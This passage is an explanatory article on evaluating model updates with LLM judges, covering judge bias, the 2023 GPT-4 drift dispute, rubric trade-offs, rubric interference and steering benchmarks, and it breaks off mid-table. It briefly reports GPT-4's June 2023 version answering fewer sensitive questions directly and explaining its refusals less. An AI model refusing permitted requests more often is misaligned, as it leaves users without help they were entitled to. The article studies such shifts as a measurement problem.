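# How reliably LLM judges separate intended behaviour changes from real quality loss

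## What a fall in a judge's score can mean

An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to score or compare the outputs of another language model. Such judges grade work that a simple program cannot check, such as a summary, advice or an explanation of a medical condition. After updating a model, developers often run the old and new versions on the same prompts and have the judge grade both sets of answers. If the average score falls, they have to decide whether the model got worse.

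That decision is hard because many updates change the answers on purpose. A developer may want a different register (formality, format, length, tone and degree of hedging) or a different safety posture (which requests the model declines, answers with a caution or answers plainly). A judge biased against the new register will give lower scores even if the answers are just as good, while a bias towards it can raise scores enough to hide a real loss of quality.

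### How a judge arrives at a score

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the material to grade, $C$ is the context around it (instructions, usually a rubric of written grading criteria, and sometimes examples), and $\oplus$ joins the two into one prompt. $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation the model generates, which can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The score is generated text, not a direct measurement of quality, and anything in the prompt can influence it, including the answer's length and use of bullet points.

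In pointwise judging, the judge sees one response and scores it, commonly from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of LLM judges, identified drawbacks of both methods. In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, though this hardly matters when there are only two versions to compare. Pointwise scores can miss subtle differences between two answers, and they are likely to shift if the judge model changes.

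A score can also fall because the judge has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes replacing one judge, Mistral-Small 3.1, with its successor, 3.2, while keeping the prompts and score threshold the same. The judge's job was to pick the top 30% of a set of proposals. After the swap, 59% of that selection changed, and the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. So a team that compares last spring's score for the old model with today's score for the new one may be measuring a change in the judge. To rule that out, the team has to rescore the old model's answers with today's judge.

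Most LLM judging is also reference-free. A reference is a text that the evaluator can treat as correct, for instance because a person wrote or validated it. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) defines a reference-based method as one that measures how closely the output matches such a text, and a reference-free method as one that uses only the output and its context. For a chat assistant, the context is the prompt and the output is the response.

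Reference-free evaluation is older than LLM judges, and so is the main objection to it. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) points out that a reference-free metric has the same input as the model it evaluates and assigns scores to possible outputs, so it is effectively a text generator itself. Using it amounts to having one model grade another, and it will tend to favour outputs like its own. For example, the metric Prism-src scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it. For a German sentence saying that a man isn't ill but just has a bad hangover (*Kater*, which also means tomcat), the correct human translation scored −1.6, while a translation in which the man has "one powerful cat" scored −0.4, which is better. The mistranslation came from a search for high-scoring outputs, so this is close to a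 worst case. Still, when an update moves a model away from the usual chatbot register, the new answers may lose points because they no longer resemble what the judge would have generated.

### Why developers use judges after an update

Cost and speed are most of the reason. People are slow and expensive, and a judge can grade thousands of answers and attach an explanation to each. The agreement figures also looked good from the start. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 and human experts picked the same winner in 85% of comparisons, against 81% for two humans, once ties were out of the count. (With ties and order-dependent verdicts included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%.)

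For updates, two details in that study matter more than the headline result. Agreement ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart, and it will usually be near the low end for two versions of one product. The study also combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single helpfulness verdict, which it lists as a limitation. A fall in that kind of score doesn't show which of the three got worse.

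OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide warns that behaviour changes between model snapshots, so developers have to keep measuring it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) stresses that providers also change hosted models without announcing a new version. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends running automated evaluations on every change to an agent and every model upgrade. These include a regression suite, which is a set of tasks the system already handles and should pass nearly 100% of the time. A decline in that pass rate, the guide states, "signals that something is broken and needs to be improved."

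The fault behind a low score may lie in the grader. The same guide describes how the model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive software setup around it, the model scored 95%.

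### Intended change, quality loss and the four cases

An intended change is a change in output behaviour that the developer wants and specified in advance. A quality loss is a fall in correctness, completeness or usefulness that the developer did not want. The first definition requires the change to be specified in advance because otherwise a team could relabel any quality loss as a design decision after seeing the scores.

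Either can occur without the other, which gives four cases.

| What the update did | What a good judge reports | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change only | No loss | False alarm: the judge reports a loss where only the intended change took place |
| Quality loss only | A loss | Missed loss: the judge does not report it |
| Both | A loss, sized without counting the intended change | Missed loss, or a real loss made to look larger or smaller |
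| Neither | No loss | Random variation that looks like a change |

Measuring that behaviour changed is the easy part. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines a drift statistic between consecutive versions $t$ and $t+1$:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as answering, abstaining or passing the matter to a person. If an assistant starts to decline one request in twenty that it used to answer, and nothing else changes, $D$ is 0.05. By *RADE*'s own account a nonzero value is no failure in itself, because the new outcomes may be better. Nor does the statistic register an answer that has become wrong while remaining an answer. It can locate a change of safety posture, then, and has nothing to offer on whether the content got worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features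 in regulated software* (2026) draws a similar line for regression suites, which should catch new factual errors or weakened refusals and should not demand identical text. Somebody, or some judge, still has to tell the difference.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Competent people can easily disagree about which of the four cases they are looking at, as they did over GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In July 2023, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June versions. In the paper's first version, accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that were directly executable fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had quietly degraded the model, and they took the paper as confirmation.

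No LLM judge was involved. The code was run against tests by the "online judge" of LeetCode, a programming practice site, and this judge is an ordinary program. The maths answers were checked against known correct answers. People still misread the resulting number, even though the scoring was about as objective as scoring can be.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied to the paper within days, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* On the code, they observed that the newer version had added text around its programs and that the paper included no check of whether the programs themselves were correct. The added text was mostly formatting. The June version put triple quotation marks before and after the code, which displays well in a chat window but makes the answer fail as a program. The revised version of the paper includes that check. With the surrounding text removed,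 GPT-4's pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

The same set of answers therefore supports either a fall of 42 points or a rise of 18, depending on whether the wrapper counts as an error. There is a case for counting it, because the prompt asked for only the code, and a program that feeds model output straight into an interpreter would have broken in June. Only OpenAI could have settled whether the wrapper was an intended change, since nobody outside the company knew what it had specified. Chishti and colleagues (2026) still cite the uncorrected drop from 52% to 10% and leave out the corrected figure of 70%.

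Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers in the maths test were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, the model's usual guess had changed, but it had been equally bad at the task all along.

That was a valid objection, but accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, when the revised paper tested 500 primes together with 500 composites. Users who asked GPT-4 about primes did get worse answers. The two results are consistent because the tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit, whereas the revised paper kept those easy ones. If GPT-4 scored the same on the primes as in the first version of the paper,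 the March model got about 70% of the composites right and the June model nearly all of them. It seems likely that the model could spot the easy composites in March but was answering "composite" to almost everything by June.

More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, which a model acquires in long and expensive initial training, from behaviour, which later, cheaper fine-tuning can change in weeks. They saw no evidence of lost capability, but conceded that a change in behaviour can hurt users about as much, because prompts and workflows built around the old behaviour stop working. For an evaluator, this concession matters more than the distinction, because a quality loss is a fall in what the model delivers, even if a better prompt could still produce the old answer.

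A less famous result in the revised paper is closer to the cases LLM judges now score. On 100 sensitive questions, the share that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and the average length of its responses fell from over 600 characters to about 140. It refused more often and explained its refusals less. Chen and his coauthors labelled these responses by hand because they found the labelling hard to automate. An LLM judge told to rate helpfulness would have had to score a change in style and a change in caution in the same short reply.

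### What a score is made of

A little algebra shows why such cases are confusing. Suppose that the judge's score for an answer is

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{bias} \times \text{feature} + \text{noise}$$

The feature is something that should not count, or should count less, such as the number of bullet points, and the bias is how many points the judge adds or takes away for each unit of it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias in much the same spirit: take an answer, change its surface while preserving its factual content and logical structure, and an unbiased judge should on average return the same score. Subtracting the old version's score from the new version's gives

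$$\Delta\text{score} = \Delta\text{quality} + \text{bias} \times \Delta\text{feature} + \text{noise}$$

A judge that gives every answer one point too many doesn't distort the comparison, because the extra point is in both scores and cancels. Even a strong bias towards bullet points cancels if both versions use them equally. But if an update removes the bullet points, the full bias appears in the score difference. The bias that distorts the comparison is therefore the judge's bias about the feature the update was meant to change. *Judging the Judges* (2026) is one of several studies to have measured a systematic style bias in LLM judges.

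Adding more prompts does not reduce the bias term, though it does average out independent noise. Noise is a real problem too. In the revised GPT-4 paper, two runs of the same version of GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey gave different answers to between 3% and 7% of the questions.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a sharper version for pairwise judging. In their model the probability that the judge picks answer $a$ over answer $b$ depends on

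$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

where $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is the feature, $c$ is the bias and $\kappa$ is a preference for whichever answer comes first. Now add $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtract $\delta$ from the bias, for any number $\delta$ at all. The additions and subtractions cancel, and every probability stays as it was. The verdicts therefore fix only the sum $\theta + cx$, which the paper calls apparent quality, and can never show how it splits. Across 48 sets of real verdicts the fit was equally good for every value of the bias, and 26 times as many comparisons changed nothing. A formula that claims to subtract the bias is relying on an assumption about quality that it did not get from the data.

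Separating an intended change in style from a real loss of quality takes extra structure in the comparison, such as the same content written in two styles, as in style-only controls. The size of the bias also varies widely between judges. Xu and colleagues found a strong preference for elaborate answers in cheap judges and none in the most capable ones, so a team can't assume that its judge does or doesn't have the bias.

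The formula is a simplification, and one of its assumptions deserves suspicion: that the judge makes the same errors on both versions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works through the case of a judge that only marks answers correct or incorrect. Let $\theta$ now be the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ the judge's chance of passing a correct answer and $q_0$ its chance of failing an incorrect one. The share that the judge passes is

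$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + J\theta, \qquad J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the same for both versions, the constant $1-q_0$ cancels and the measured difference is $J$ times the true one. With a $J$ of 0.4, a real fall of five percentage points in accuracy is measured as two, which is easy to dismiss as noise. If the error rates differ between versions, this scaling no longer holds, and the measured difference can even have the wrong sign. Fiedler found such differences in error rates. On biology questions, a judge built on Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Those two models came from different companies, and an update to a single model may well shift the judge's error rates less, but a deliberate change of register could plausibly shift them.

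Finally, the change in quality is an average over prompts, so it can hide changes in individual answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can raise mean accuracy while individual answers get worse. GPT-4's June 2023 version scored about four points lower than the March version on a US medical licensing exam, but 12.2% of its answers had changed. It corrected some old mistakes and made a larger number of new ones.

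### An invented example

In this invented example, a company updates its health-information assistant with two changes specified in advance: it should answer in short, plain prose, and it should decline to name doses of certain prescription drugs. To check whether anything else has got worse, the team collects 220 prompts that don't ask for a dose and so shouldn't trigger the new refusals. An LLM judge scores each answer from the old and new versions separately, without a reference answer, on a seven-point scale. The mean score falls from 5.6 to 5.2.

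The score fell by 0.4, which many combinations of quality change and judge bias could produce. Quality may have stayed the same while the judge deducted 0.4 for brevity and missing bullet points, which would make the drop a false alarm. Quality may have fallen by 0.4 with no judge bias. Or quality may have fallen by 0.7 while the judge's bias towards plain prose added 0.3 to the score.

The old answer to a question about headaches might have listed the warning signs that call for urgent care, and the new one might fit the same signs into two sentences or leave one out. Or the assistant might now apply the dose rule too broadly and decline to discuss whether two medicines interact, although nobody asked how much to take. That would also be a quality loss, since the developer specified a refusal only for doses. The 220 prompts can't show whether the dose rule works either, because a new version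 that still named every dose when asked could have scored the same 5.2.

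## Defining the intended change and scoring it apart from quality

Before an evaluator can call a lower score a false alarm, someone has to write down what the update should change, what must stay the same, and what the team is willing to give up. When the update is meant to shorten answers, deciding what to give up is the hardest part, because an answer can't get much shorter without losing something. Until someone decides what can be left out, evaluators have no fixed standard for judging whether a shorter answer is complete.

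For the invented health assistant, the statement might look like this:

| | Short, plain prose | Declining to name doses |
|---|---|---|
| Should change | At most 120 words, everyday language, no bullet points or headings | The assistant declines to name a dose of any prescription drug on the company's list and refers the user to a pharmacist or doctor |
| Must stay the same | Correct facts, a direct answer to the question, every warning sign that calls for urgent care | Answers about side effects, interactions and what a drug is for |
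| May be given up | Background on causes, extra examples, rare explanations for a symptom | Convenience for users who only want to confirm a dose |

Some entries are easier to check than others. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, a benchmark that specifies behaviour at three levels: what to express, how to express it, and a concrete marker that appears in the text. In one example, the aim is more redundancy, the strategy is to rephrase each statement immediately, and the marker is the string "(i.e.,". For the health assistant, the aim is plainer answers, the strategy is to answer first and explain in one short paragraph, and the marker is the limit of 120 words with no bullet points.

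A program can check the marker, so judge bias doesn't affect that check. But a marker is easy to satisfy badly. For example, a 110-word answer can still be full of jargon. Xu and colleagues also warn that strict markers may interfere with following the user's request. The judge scores the two upper levels and everything in the second row of the table.

### Why one overall score can't do the job

When a developer asks which of two answers is better overall, the judge has to weigh the criteria against one another, often without being given weights. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term *silent value completion* for one result, in which the judge names a winner that the rubric doesn't determine and doesn't state the extra premise the verdict needs. The term describes only the unsupported verdict, not the judge's internal reasoning or intent.

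Their example is a question about how to get to campus. Answer A offers two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while answer B recommends one in a few words. Each answer passes two of four criteria:

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
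| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. The rubric allows either weighting, or any in between.

In general, let $x_k$ be A's score minus B's on criterion $k$, and let $W$ be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The possible differences in overall value then fill the interval

$$\left[\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k,\; \max_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k\right]$$

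The rubric supports A only if the whole interval is above zero, and B only if the whole interval is below zero. In the travel example the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so the judge should withhold a verdict. More careful scoring wouldn't help, because the four scores are already exact. To reach a verdict, somebody has to decide whether the person asking wants options or a recommendation.

The health assistant's old and new answers will often fit this pattern, since the old answer has more detail and the new one is shorter and plainer. If a judge picks the old answer, the new one may have lost quality, or the judge may just give detail more weight than the company does.

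### What judges do when the rubric leaves the winner open

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test whether judges withhold a verdict when they should. It generates simple tasks, such as sums, number sequences and unit conversions, and pairs of answers to each. A program checks which of five criteria each answer meets: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11. One includes both supporting facts the rubric requires but exceeds the nine-word limit, while the other stays within the limit but omits a fact.

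In 2,566 of the 4,200 pairs, one answer is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. In another 289, the two answers are tied on every criterion. The remaining 1,345 are conflicts, where each answer is ahead on at least one criterion.

In the main test, the judges saw only which answer was ahead on each criterion, not the answers themselves. Their instructions were to name a winner if no criterion counted against it, and otherwise to report that the comparison was level or undetermined. The instructions explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority votes. Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, got every case without a conflict right. When the criteria favoured different answers, the rule allowed no winner, but Mistral-Small-24B named one in 9% of cases and GLM-4-9B in 81%. The other four did so in between 10% and 26% of cases.

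Swapping the labels A and B showed that many of these choices depended on order. GLM-4-9B, for instance, picked whichever answer came first in both orders for 766 pairs. In the 577 cases where a model picked the same answer both times, it always picked the one favoured by more criteria, matching the majority vote that the rule had banned.

That result came from a prompt that explicitly told the models to hold back. Pan and colleagues also gave the same models an ordinary prompt, which told them to consider every criterion and say which answer was better overall, with ties allowed. The models named a winner 97% to 100% of the time on the 849 conflicts that stay unresolved even if correctness counts at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as each of the other criteria. They weren't disobeying the ordinary prompt, which didn't tell them to hold back, but that prompt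 is close to what a developer comparing two versions would naturally write.

Reasoning nearly eliminates the rule-breaking. Three models that wrote out their reasoning before answering broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. They also judged all 3,402 non-conflicts correctly, so they weren't avoiding violations just by declining to choose.

Reasoning can't make up for an unstated trade-off, though. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 presentations in total. Under the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it named one 176 times, and in 119 of those (29.8% of the 400) it stated no premise for the choice. Misreading mostly doesn't explain these choices, because the model had scored all five criteria correctly in 153 of the 176. The required output format changed along with the instruction,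 so the comparison doesn't isolate the instruction's effect, and the tasks are artificial.

Those 176 verdicts were unevenly distributed. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 5% of conflicts with one criterion on each side, 66% of those with two against one, and 96% of those with four against one. When it named a winner in the uneven conflicts, it always chose the answer with more criteria in its favour. If ordinary rubrics work the same way, the number of criteria a developer writes for each concern sets that concern's weight. A team that splits register into four criteria and leaves warning signs as one would then count register four times and warning signs once, probably without meaning to.

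### Declaring the trade-offs

The last row of the health assistant's statement is meant to replace the judge's unstated premise with the company's stated one. A team doesn't have to fix exact weights for this. Pan and colleagues show that limits on the weights can be enough. They use HUMAINE, a dataset of human judgments on four criteria, including one for trust, ethics and safety.

Safety can have a weight of up to 0.55 and each of the other three criteria up to 0.40, with a minimum of 0.10 for all four. Suppose only communication style favours answer B and the other three criteria favour A. Even if style gets its maximum weight, A wins by 0.60 to 0.40, so A wins under every permitted weighting. If only safety favours B, its maximum weight puts B ahead by 0.55 to 0.45, but other permitted weightings put A ahead, so the rule gives no verdict. In HUMAINE, these limits settled 518 conflicts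 of three criteria against one and left open the 238 in which safety stood alone.

Any system of weights is too lenient on a missing warning sign, because enough small gains can offset the loss. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes need a separate rule. The health team should have such a rule and count any answer that drops a warning sign as a loss, however well it does on everything else.

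A judge can apply a declared rule correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if its scores are wrong. On 23 pairs of chat answers, four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol applied the explicit rule to its own scores without error but still named a winner in 16 of 45 presentations, because it had scored the criteria differently from the raters. Evaluators therefore need to check separately whether the judge's scores agree with people's, and whether it applies a changed safety policy that the rubric states plainly.

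### How steering research separates behaviour from quality

Researchers who work on activation steering face a more extreme version of the developer's problem. They change a model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes internally while generating text. A common method is to average the activations for answers that show some behaviour, subtract the average for answers that don't, and add the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations during generation. If the strength is too high, the text becomes incoherent, so the researchers score the target behaviour and the quality of the text separately.

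The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) scores concept, instruction-following and fluency separately because a single score failed. When a prompt asked the judge to rate a response on both the instruction and the target concept, the judge usually ignored a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. An overall score can therefore also miss the absence of the intended change, so a developer's update that was supposed to shorten answers and didn't could still get a good score.

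The opposite error is to measure only the behaviour. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction and changes from its overseers, and asked whether it would mind a change to its conversational style. At steering strength 2, it agreed in fluent English, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answer 5 on a scale from −5 to 5. At strength 10, it began by agreeing and then got stuck repeating "What's gonna be even better?" The judge still gave this answer a 3 for corrigibility, and only the separate fluency score, 0 out of 2, showed that the text had broken down.

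Some papers use only two scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, calls the judge once for the concept and once for fluency and coherence. This is enough to catch broken text, but a fluent answer can still be a poor one. The coherence prompt in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) tells the judge that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100. A short, well-written health answer that omits a warning sign would easily pass such a test.

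Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, added the missing measurement. They gave two Llama models 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects, and tried to produce answers in each of 14 styles, such as funny, concise or empathetic. They compared a plain prompt that requested the style with Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a request into edits of the model's internal features. They used GPT-4o-mini to score behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5, and checked accuracy against an answer key.

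| | No style request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B: behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer gets a higher behaviour score than the prompt on both models, but it also lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on the smaller model and 13.5 on the larger one.

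The effect on accuracy varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. On the smaller model, steering towards "concise and direct" left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards "educational and accessible" cut it to 24.7%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among four options. This was partly because responses without a valid final answer counted as wrong. Either style could reasonably suit a health assistant, and it would be hard to predict from their names that one would be so much more damaging.

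Coherence was only a rough guide to accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.3 across individual responses on both models. Responses with a coherence score near 1 were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for those with a score of 5. A sharp drop in coherence is therefore a good warning sign, but a perfect coherence score is weak evidence that the content is still accurate.

It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary updates. Sprejer and colleagues tested one steering tool at its default strength, with one judge and no human check of its scores. They conclude that the damage comes mainly from the steering mechanism and not from the requested styles, since prompting for the same styles did no harm. That inference is a bit weaker than it looks, because prompting barely changed the behaviour, by 0.2 points on the small model and 0.02 on the large one. Retraining a model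 also differs from both steering and prompting. But with ordinary updates too, the behaviour score can go up while accuracy collapses, and an evaluator will notice only by measuring both.

### Filtering on quality or multiplying the scores

An ordinary average is a poor way to combine the separate scores, because a high score on one can offset a zero on the other. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the stuck answer's scores are 0.8 for corrigibility and 0 for fluency. Averaging them gives 0.4, while multiplying them gives 0.

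Several steering papers use the harmonic mean, a close relative of the product. For two scores $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

and it also falls to zero if either score does. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) applies it to three scores, with an explicit rule that a zero on any of them makes the total zero. According to *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), the harmonic mean penalises responses that earn a high behaviour score by repeating keywords at the expense of readability.

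Hundia and colleagues instead use fluency as a filter. They accept a steering strength only if more than 28 of 32 responses score at least 1 out of 2 for fluency, then choose among the accepted strengths by behaviour score alone.

Whether the intended change is scored alone or combined with quality can change which method wins. In Xu and colleagues' SteerEval results, a trained steering method called RePS beat a prompt with three examples at expressing a broad sentiment target on the model Gemma-2-9B, by 3.27 to 2.97 out of 4. But the prompt won by 3.35 to 3.21 on the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores.

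Both approaches have a weakness as regression tests. The filter misses any decline that stays above its bar. If every response slipped from 2 to 1 for fluency, the setting would still pass. A combined score registers the decline, but other gains can offset it. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports a case of this on the model Gemma-2-2B. Compared with prompting, its method raised the concept score from 0.74 to 1.42 and fluency from 1.06 to 1.67, while the instruction score fell from 1.77 to 1.47. The harmonic mean still rose from 1.05 to 1.51, and a product would have risen too. Someone who saw only the combined score would not know that the answers had got worse at doing what the user asked.

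The result also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after they are combined. Jafari and colleagues' combined figures match the harmonic means of the averaged scores. With this method, a few responses with a zero score hardly change the result, whereas taking the harmonic mean for each response first would have given each of them a combined score of zero.

Combined scores make sense in steering research, where the aim is often to rank methods and more of the target behaviour is usually better. An intended change to a product usually has a set target instead. The health team wants answers under 120 words, and a 15-word answer meets that target no better than a 90-word one. Brevity also shouldn't make up for dropping a warning sign. A filter is closer to what the team needs, provided it compares the new version with the old one on each quality criterion rather than with a fixed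 minimum. The behaviour score can then measure separately whether the update achieved its purpose.

### Judging criteria one at a time

Separate scores are of limited use if they influence one another. When a judge gets all the criteria in one prompt, its verdict on one criterion can depend on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this *rubric interference* and tests for it in four ways: comparing a criterion judged alone with the same criterion judged in a list, comparing shorter lists with longer ones, reordering the list, and adding irrelevant criteria. The answer being judged stays the same throughout, so an ideal judge would give the same verdict on a criterion each time.

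The first test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with an average of 11.5 yes-or-no criteria each. The judge Qwen3-32B evaluated the criteria both one at a time and together in a list, and its verdicts matched on every criterion for only 36% of the conversations. Random variation can't explain the mismatches, since repeated evaluations by the same judge agreed at least 98% of the time.

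The 36% figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because a single changed verdict makes the whole conversation count as a mismatch. On individual criteria, the two methods agreed 88.7% of the time. Still, about one verdict in nine changed, which is a lot when the evaluator is looking for a small difference between two versions. Disagreement also grows with the number of criteria. On scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

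One case in the study shows how interference can mislead. The answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics was plausible but imprecise and cited no source. Judged alone, it scored 3 out of 5 for comprehension and 3 for factuality. Judged together with readability, it scored 4 and 2. The judge described the concept as accurate but uncited in the first judgement, but found no factual evidence at all in the second. Both pairs of scores add up to 6, so the total would have hidden the change. A team watching only factuality would have seen a loss caused entirely by the prompt's layout.

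Interference can also pull scores together. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes judges that give similar scores on all the criteria in a list, which is known in human raters as the halo effect. With the health assistant, a judge that scores the plain style low might also mark down completeness, and one that scores it high might overlook an omission. Because interference can push scores either apart or together, a simple correction can't be subtracted afterwards.

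Human raters also show halo effects, perhaps stronger ones than LLM judges do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of 12 LLM judges on student essays, found halo effects in the judges. But when people and judges scored the same essays with the same instrument, one of the two human raters showed a halo effect at least as strong as any judge's. The halo effect is therefore not a reason to replace the judge with a person who fills in the same long form.

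Judging each criterion in a separate call prevents the other criteria from influencing its score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, use this as their primary method because of the halo effect. Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria, although they report that the cost rises far less. For the health assistant, scoring four quality criteria on 220 prompts and two versions would take 1,760 calls instead of 440.

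It is less clear whether separate verdicts are more accurate. On HealthBench, the two larger Qwen judges agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged one criterion at a time (for Qwen3-32B, 83.0% against 81.5% with the whole list). Two smaller judges agreed with it more often when given the whole list (for Qwen3-8B, 77.3% against 72.9%). GPT-4.1 can itself be wrong, so these results are only weak evidence about accuracy. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* acknowledges that related criteria may sometimes give a judge useful context. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three LLM judges both ways and reached the same main conclusions, which concern how those judges compare with cheaper classifier-like models.

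The better argument for separate calls is that each score keeps its meaning when other criteria change. If a team adds a tone criterion next month, this month's completeness scores remain comparable with later ones. With a joint prompt, adding that criterion could shift all the scores.

Splitting a rubric has drawbacks. *Curse of Knowledge* warns that judges tend to overlook whatever the rubric doesn't mention, so a judge given four criteria can miss a loss on a fifth. One more call that asks the judge for any other error or omission would help catch such losses and take little compute. Criteria can also depend on one another, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out, and a simple weighted sum ignores this. An answer shouldn't earn points for explaining a warning sign clearly if it names the wrong sign, so the team has to check correctness first and count clarity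 only if the answer passes.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call only prevents the other criteria from influencing its score. The judge still reads the whole answer, so a judge biased against short, plain prose can give such an answer a lower completeness score even when the prompt doesn't mention style.

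## Choosing what the judge sees: references, pairs and the stated intention

A judge that scores completeness uses its own idea of a complete answer unless the prompt supplies one. The prompt can include a reference answer, a source document, the other version's answer or a note about the update, but each can lead to a different kind of mistake.

| What the judge sees besides the question and answer | Error to expect |
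|---|---|
| Nothing | Misses errors it doesn't know are errors, and marks down answers unlike its own |
| The old model's answer, as a reference | Marks the new answer down for differing, even where the difference is intended |
| An expert's answer | Marks down correct content that the expert left out |
| The source behind the answer | Fails to find the relevant passage if the source is long |
| A list of required facts | Overlooks false statements about anything not on the list |
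| The other version's answer, side by side | Lets the order of the answers sway the verdict |
| A note on the intended change | Excuses a real omission as part of the change |

### When the judge can't answer the question itself

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders and without a reference answer. In 14 of the 20 judgments, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and put its solution into the judge's prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

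That works only if the judge's own solution is right. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, reviewed the 40 references GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

They then tested how a bad reference affects judging. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and human annotators graded 1,200 answers from six models to these and the 40 older questions. Five of the models judged the same answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. Because the judges had also answered the questions, the results can be split by whether the judge got the question right. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement,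 0 is chance), was as follows:

| Judging method | GPT-4o's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
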